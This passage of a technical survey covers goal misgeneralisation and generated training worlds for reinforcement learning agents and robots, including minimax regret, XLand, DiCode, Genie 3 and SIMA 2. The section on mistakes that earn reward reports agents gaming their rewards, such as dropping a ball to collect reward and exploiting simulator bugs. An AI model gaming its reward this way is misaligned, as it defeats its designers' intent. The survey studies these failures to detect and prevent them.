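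On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the network receives each colour of light in a separate channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent learned to detect the yellow line mainly through one channel, and that which one was arbitrary. An agent that relied on green light would then tend to treat a green line as its goal. This explains only part of the variation, and in Brown and Young's mazes, described earlier, shape usually mattered more than colour. These results don't give designers a general rule they could use instead of a test.

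In the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was carrying. The proxy goal, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the reward, and many real tasks have such steps. A robot searching for a cup might similarly learn to open every cupboard, including those it has no reason to search.

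### How a proxy goal survives training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can leave a proxy goal in place. Let R be the intended goal and P the proxy, and let V_R(π, θ) be policy π's expected return in level θ under the intended goal. They classify levels as follows:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for P is also best for R. Training there can't discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible.
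- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for P falls more than C short of the best possible V_R.

Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of the levels in use are C-distinguishing, and all others are non-distinguishing. As before, J_train and J_deploy are the average returns in training and in use, here measured under the intended goal, with all returns between 0 and 1. Because training is imperfect, suppose it guarantees only a policy whose J_train is within ε of the maximum.

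The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, some policy π pursues the proxy as well as possible in use and satisfies both

J_train(π) ≥ max J_train − ε

J_deploy(π) < max J_deploy − βC

For example, suppose the cup is away from the sink in 1% of training kitchens. A robot that always goes to the sink loses nothing in the other 99%, and at most 1 in each of these, so its average loss is at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

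If training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this robot. If the cup is away from the sink in 99% of customers' kitchens, the robot may fail in all of those kitchens.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The likelihood depends on which goal the network learns more easily. In CoinRun, the reward from 2% of levels was evidently enough for the agents to learn about the coin.

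The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the aim of many of the level-choosing algorithms described earlier. Suppose a policy's largest regret in any level is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve. Then, whatever the mixture of levels in use,

J_deploy(π) ≥ max J_deploy − ε

If the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, and so is its average regret over any mixture of levels. The robot that always goes to the sink has a regret of up to 1 when the cup is on the table, which rules it out however rare such kitchens are in training.

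The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything it needs, as in the T-junction with a hidden goal, because some regret is then unavoidable. The two theorems also use ε differently. The first requires the agent to get within ε of the best average return, while the second requires it to get within ε of the best return in every level, which is usually much harder to achieve in training.

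### Finding the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the share at which agents trained by domain randomisation learned the intended goal.

| World | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
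|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

To rule out a lack of skill, the researchers also scored the agents on how well they pursued the proxy, a score they never used in training. When agents did badly at the intended goal in distinguishing levels, they did well at the proxy, and they still did well in the usual levels.

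The shares in the table depend on how the agent sees the world. In the dish experiment, the agent's observation had six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, domain randomisation often worked even at small shares. Longer training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually learned to prefer the cheese after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps gave worse results than most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

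Those methods were versions of robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL. With the cheese in the corner, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when it used the exact regret, and then it worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. The researchers could calculate exact regret only because a program could solve these small mazes, and calculating it wouldn't be possible in a furnished kitchen.

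Their practical estimate, which is similar to MaxMC, subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in the level. In keys and chests, this made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation, because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are few chests among many keys. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, but the agent averages 1.5 and its highest return so far is 1.6 (invented figures). Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is 0.1, so the algorithm ignores a level that would expose the proxy. ACCEL's edits then fill its memory with copies of less useful levels. The newer estimate by Mead and colleagues did better than older ones in mazes with a key and a locked door, so it would be worth trying here.

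Both the theory and the experiments depend on the agent being able to train in distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and alter such levels but couldn't create them from ordinary ones, so it failed when the original distribution had none. It succeeded with the same distribution when the researchers let its edits move the cheese anywhere. Regret-based selection can therefore help a designer who doesn't know the proxy, provided the generator or the edits can produce levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal.

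The reward must also be correct in these rare levels. For example, if the cup robot's reward program checks only whether the gripper closes at the sink, it will reward the wrong behaviour in levels where the cup is on the table, and choosing more such levels will reinforce the mistake.

If no levels that distinguish between the possible goals are available before deployment, the agent may need help afterwards. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that can ask a supervisor what to do, and measures how often they get the coin for a given number of requests. An agent has to notice that it needs help, which is difficult because a level with a moved coin may look familiar.

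### Robots that repeat the old task

Similar failures occur in much larger networks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave vision-language-action models new instructions in simulated scenes from their training. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's old task in 78.6%. Another, π0.5, carried out the new task in 13.2% and the old one in 60.9%. The models completed the old tasks too often for a general lack of skill to explain the results.

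Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of the original tasks and π0.5 in 51.7%. But in a set of ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, where a robot needs the instruction to know which task to do, they succeeded only about 10% of the time without it, the rate expected from picking one of the ten at random.

*APT* (2026) describes the problem with a bound that resembles the first theorem above. Let ε be the remaining uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen the image. Then

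lowest loss using the image alone ≤ lowest loss using both + ε

If each scene nearly always appears with one particular instruction, ε is close to zero, and a robot that ignores instructions predicts the demonstrated movements almost as well as one that follows them.

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may be repeating the task it associates with the scene, or it may be going where the named object usually stood. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models for these two proxies in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They first swapped the requested object with another. Five models almost always reached for the object's old position, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Both proxies lead to the old position in this test, so the researchers then kept the scene and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The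 other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scenes.

They also found that π0.5's attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position, although the arm usually didn't. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement, leaving only the route through the image, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200 by a stricter count. In the original scenes, the same change left 199 of 200 reaches correct. The model could often find the moved object, but a habit that worked perfectly in training overrode this ability.

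Scores well below chance can show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests whether robots pick the correct object from a pair, using only objects and positions from their training. GR00T-N1.6 was always right when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue". Guessing would score 50%, so the robot must have been consistently following a wrong rule. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the robot apparently learned the movement instead of the colour. On the colour instructions, π0.5 scored 70% and 35% and often stopped moving, which looks more like a breakdown than a wrong goal.

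These robots learned from demonstrations, so the experiments don't directly replicate the coin result, where the agents learned from reward. An arm that returns to an old position may be replaying a memorised movement rather than pursuing a goal. A researcher could check by blocking the usual path and seeing whether the arm finds another way to the same place.

### A test for the cup robot

A designer can test for proxy goals in the following way:

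1. List everything that coincides with reward in training. For the cup robot, this might include the sink, the cup's colour, the side of the counter, the usual task in that kitchen, and intermediate steps such as opening cupboards.
2. For each item, build test levels that separate it from the cup and leave everything else familiar. If the cup moves to the table, the robot should already have practised picking up other objects there, so that a failure isn't simply due to a new movement.
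3. Record whether the robot reaches the cup first, reaches the proxy first or reaches neither.
4. Measure how often it would reach the cup by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that competent agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to another. In a real kitchen, the designer can remove the cup and count how often the robot passes its position.
5. Repeat the test with several training runs. If one run in ten produces a different goal, five runs will all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

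As an invented example, suppose the robot reaches the cup first in 12 of 100 test kitchens, the empty sink first in 80, and neither in 8. If it also passes the cup's position in 10 of 100 kitchens with the cup removed, the 12 successes are no evidence that it looks for cups. It has evidently learned to go to the sink. If it had instead reached neither place in 80 kitchens, the designer should first suspect that it lacks skill or has learned a proxy missing from the list.

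The time an agent takes to reach an object can help distinguish these cases. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, a trained agent took about 4 steps and a random agent about 96. An agent that quickly reaches the wrong object is still competent, but one that wanders for 90 steps probably isn't pursuing either object.

If the test shows that the robot has learned a proxy, the designer can add levels that separate the proxy from the cup. The grid-world results suggest making these about 10% of training levels at first, rather than 1%, if the algorithm samples levels at random. The cup should appear in many places, since a few positions close to the sink may only teach the robot to search a slightly larger area. The designer should also keep some positions out of training and use them to repeat the test, to find out whether the robot now looks for the cup or has only memorised more places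 to go.

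## Building very large and machine-generated worlds

People can design a few hundred kitchens by hand, but a robot learning to handle cups may need many thousands if the cup, the furniture and the task all vary independently. Designers have three main ways to produce that many worlds. A program can pick settings from a large space of possible tasks, as the ProcTHOR house generator does. A language model can write the code or the room layout for each world. A neural network trained on video can generate the world frame by frame as the agent moves through it.

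### A large space of simple games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a 3D world built at DeepMind with platforms, ramps and movable objects. The agent sees the world in first person and receives its goal as a list of alternatives, such as holding a purple sphere near a yellow one or keeping an opponent in view. It earns a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal is met, and an episode lasts 900 steps.

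The number of possible games is very large because the parts combine freely. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three relations from the 200 or so available. A goal with three alternatives, each made of three relations, therefore has about 2 × 10¹⁸ versions, and a game that gives each of two players one such goal has about 5 × 10³⁶, including some duplicates. Stooke and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, more than 10³⁷. Each game can take place in any of more than 10¹⁶ landscapes, even counting only those that measure 9 × 9 tiles.

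The games vary less than these numbers suggest. They all have the same physics, and the movable objects come in only three colours and four shapes. XLand is therefore good for practising new combinations of these elements, but it never introduces anything outside them, such as a wet glass. Kinetix, the world of physics puzzles mentioned earlier, has the same limit because all its levels use the same few kinds of parts.

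Most random XLand tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. The agent and a player that acted at random each tried a new task ten times. The researchers kept the task for training only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Without this filter, the score the agent exceeded in 90% of test games fell by about 65%.

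The main test had 11,746 tasks, made from 1,678 combinations of landscape and game with seven co-players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and people couldn't have solved the rest either. Earning some reward is a low bar, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. None of the test tasks appeared in training, but they came from a very similar generator, so the test mostly measured the easiest kind of generalisation.

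Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator would produce rarely or never, such as Capture the Flag. The agent's average return on these was 585 out of a possible 900, so it did at least 65% as well as the best possible policy. In one task, the agent's target stood on a platform without a ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. This is weak evidence that the agent can plan to use tools, because it was a single episode and, as Stooke and colleagues acknowledge, the agent may just tend to move things around when it is stuck.

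Each agent trained on eight of Google's TPU chips and took about 50,000 steps per second. At that speed, the 20-billion-step runs used in some of the comparisons take over four and a half days. The full method trained five generations of agents, several at a time, with each new generation learning partly from the best agent of the previous one.

### Rules that the agent has to discover

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules that change from task to task. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace both. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. With these rules, XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

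The trained agent, AdA, did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks drawn from the training distribution, without any change to its network. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates, though the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even 10⁴⁰ tasks can leave out something that people find easy.

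The Adaptive Agents Team tested the effect of task diversity by training agents on pools of two sizes. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games. The larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially those where agents did worst. The larger of the two networks tested benefited more from the larger pool.

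The pool of 200 million tasks had only 4,000 landscapes, and an agent could have memorised features of those. This may explain why the pool was too small, even though 10,000 levels were enough in most Procgen games. The larger pool had more landscapes and more games, so we can't tell whether the smaller one had too few landscapes or too few games. Training on 50,000 landscapes with the original 50,000 games would help to separate the two explanations. The team trained only one agent per setting, because earlier runs had varied little.

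The curriculum also mattered. The team compared uniform sampling with a filter like the earlier one and with prioritised level replay, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both methods strongly outperformed uniform sampling, and replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials. Well-tuned random sampling was hard to beat in some of the smaller worlds described earlier, but XLand is probably more like Sokoban, where a random level is seldom useful.

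A varied world wasn't enough by itself. Agents with an ordinary recurrent memory failed to adapt in these tasks, while agents that could look back at particular past moments succeeded. The single-player version of AdA also needed 100 billion training steps, after starting with help from a smaller agent that had already been trained.

### Levels written as code

A language model can change more than the settings a programmer thought to expose. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used one to write training levels for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and descend into dungeons. Agents usually learn the early skills quickly and then stop improving. The method, DiCode, works in a cycle:

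1. Choose an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, provided the agent still mostly fails any levels already derived from it.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and ask it to describe a suitable next level.
3. Have the model turn the description into a program that sets the map, the starting equipment, some of the rules and the goal.
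4. Discard programs that don't run, and train the agent on the rest, on older levels and on the original game.

In one case, the model detected that the agent had mastered making iron armour with materials and workstations nearby. The next level it generated removed some of this help and added another objective.

After two billion steps, agents trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.55 in 1,024 new Craftax worlds. The next best method, ordinary training on the game without a curriculum, reached 41.59, so none of the three other curricula tested improved on it. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, which the other agents almost never did.

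The table gives the average return when Mitsides and colleagues changed one part of the method.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the earlier level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

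The last row is the most informative for a designer. The language model could still write any level, but the agent did no better than with ordinary training. Machine-written variety helped here only when the levels were adapted to what the agent could already do.

The comparison with the other curricula is uneven, because they could choose only the random seed that determines the terrain, while DiCode could also give the agent a sword or weaken its enemies. The methods trained for the same number of steps, but a DiCode run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training. Those figures leave out the four graphics processors that ran the language model. Compiling new levels took up nearly half of the 32 hours. Ordinary training could have run for about seven billion steps in that time, but the study doesn't compare DiCode with a run of that length.

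The test also used new maps of Craftax itself, which made up a fifth of DiCode's training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written levels can help an agent master a difficult game, but it doesn't test transfer to a different one. About 40% of the programs failed to run. The rest used the game's own engine, so the language model could rearrange the world and adjust its rules but couldn't invent new physics.

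Yeo and colleagues apply a similar idea to furnished rooms. In one call, a language model examines an overhead picture of the robot's route and lists problems, such as passing too close to a table. In a second call, a language model proposes moving or turning one piece of furniture to make the robot practise where it is weak. If the piece would overlap another object in its new position, the program slides it towards that position and stops at the last free spot.

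This prevents a chair from ending up inside a bed, but the chair could still block the only way to the fridge. Language models also misjudge the effects of moving things, so the researchers experimented with showing the model the altered room and asking whether the change had worked. They produced examples of modified rooms but didn't retrain a robot in them, so we don't yet know whether such rooms teach more than random rearrangements do. DiCode's results are only indirect evidence that they do.

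### Worlds generated frame by frame

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 uses a neural network instead of a conventional game engine. The network generates each new image from what came before and from the user's keyboard and mouse actions. A designer can start a world with a written description or a picture, so Genie 3 can show almost anything someone can describe.

This freedom makes the world harder to control and to score. Yeo and colleagues point out that a written prompt doesn't allow precise changes to a scene. Testing for a proxy goal, for example, can require moving only the cup, which takes one line of code in an ordinary simulator. A learned world also has no list of object positions from which a program could check whether the robot has the cup.

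Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used Genie 3 to test SIMA 2, an agent trained only in video games and research simulators. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model that watches the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then through reinforcement learning. In photorealistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3, it could walk to places and objects that the user named. The team gives examples rather than a success rate, so the result shows that such transfer can happen but not how reliably.

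SIMA 2 then practised in Genie 3's urban scenes and was tested in natural ones. Another copy of Gemini scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

This is a harder test than one on new seeds from one small generator, because streets and forests look very different. But Genie 3 produced both, so they may share visual quirks and unrealistic physics. Gemini also supplied both the training reward and the test score. If Gemini tends to score confident walking highly, SIMA 2 could have learned to walk confidently without finding more mushrooms. Human judges could check this by scoring the same videos without knowing which came from the trained agent.

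Training in learned worlds is also slow unless many copies run at once. Genie 3 runs in real time. An XLand agent takes 7.5 steps per second of game time but trains on 50,000 steps per second of real time, so matching that rate would take about 6,700 simultaneous copies of a real-time world.

### The pretrained model's share

SIMA 2 also played two games it had never trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In both, its success rate was more than ten percentage points above that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 completed 26 of them at least once, while SIMA 1 completed two.

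The team also tested people who played other video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. Strict time limits partly explain these low figures. People improved so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks, so the comparison covers only the first few minutes in a new game.

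Many different training games could explain this transfer, but so could Gemini's knowledge. There is some evidence for each:

- Gemini without gameplay training succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the training worlds, and a larger version in 7.0%. The gameplay was therefore necessary for competent control, at least with these 2025 models.
- SIMA 1 had trained on most of the same games but did poorly in new ones. It had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so it had little other knowledge to draw on.
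- SIMA 2 follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English. That ability must come from Gemini.

Minecraft is a poor test of how much the training worlds contribute, because the internet is full of text and pictures about the game. ASKA is a better test because it became available only in June 2024, but an agent that knows about campfires in general can still recognise one in ASKA.

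SIMA 2 also had more training stages than SIMA 1, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini. To measure the effect of the worlds, researchers would have to train the same Gemini model on one, three and ten games with the same amount of gameplay, much as Choi and colleagues varied the number of scenes for one robot model. Without that experiment, SIMA 2 is good evidence that a pretrained model and varied games work well together, but only weakly indicates how many games are needed.

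The gameplay training also damaged some of Gemini's other abilities. After both stages, it scored 8% lower in coding, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science than the original model. The team considers these losses modest, but they would matter if the cup robot also had to answer questions about medicines in the kitchen.

SIMA 2 adapted to ASKA by practising in it. One copy of Gemini set tasks and another scored the attempts. At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it passed Gemini's threshold on all of them. The same objection about the scorer applies, but a separate run provided a more independent check. People guided the improved agent through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

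### Mistakes that earn reward

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can exploit faults in their worlds, and nobody can inspect billions of levels for such faults. Some are in the reward rule rather than the physics, as in one of XLand's handwritten tasks. The agent had to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. An agent from the fourth generation kept lifting the ball and dropping it, and earned reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body.

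Mitsides and colleagues had to prevent a similar problem in DiCode. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating, and agents collected those instead of pursuing the goal of a generated level. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent was ignoring. They fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the original game.

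Other faults are in the simulated world itself. Stooke and colleagues found a test task that was impossible because a rare physics bug had put an object out of reach. An impossible level wastes some practice, but a level easier than reality can do more harm. Suppose a bug occasionally lets the cup robot's gripper pass through a closed cupboard door. If the reward program checks only whether the robot has the cup, reinforcement learning will encourage the robot to push against doors.

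An algorithm that chooses levels could make this worse. If the robot got a cup through the door once but usually fails, a regret estimate based on its best return would rank the level highly, and the robot would keep practising there. Learned video worlds may be especially prone to such faults because nothing forces objects to stay solid or remain in place while the robot looks away. Mitsides and colleagues cite such invented physics as a reason for using a fixed game engine.

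A designer can look for physical errors in a simulation by having a simulated robot and a real one make the same movements. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation, then varies the objects, clutter, physics and camera position. In a box-packing task, the company ran identical commands on the simulated and real robots and found that the objects' movements closely matched.

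World Labs says that policies trained only in its simulations transfer directly to several kinds of real robot. Peng and colleagues had already trained a puck-pushing arm without real robot data. World Labs also builds each simulation from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations. Its claim therefore concerns tasks that someone has measured carefully, which are much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

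Matching a demonstration is also a limited check, because people don't demonstrate the strange movements that exploit a bug. The designer should therefore replay the trained robot's most successful episodes, first in a second simulator with different physics code and then, if they look safe, on the real arm. If the robot gets the cup in one simulator and hits the cupboard door in the other, the designer should inspect the door before generating more kitchens.
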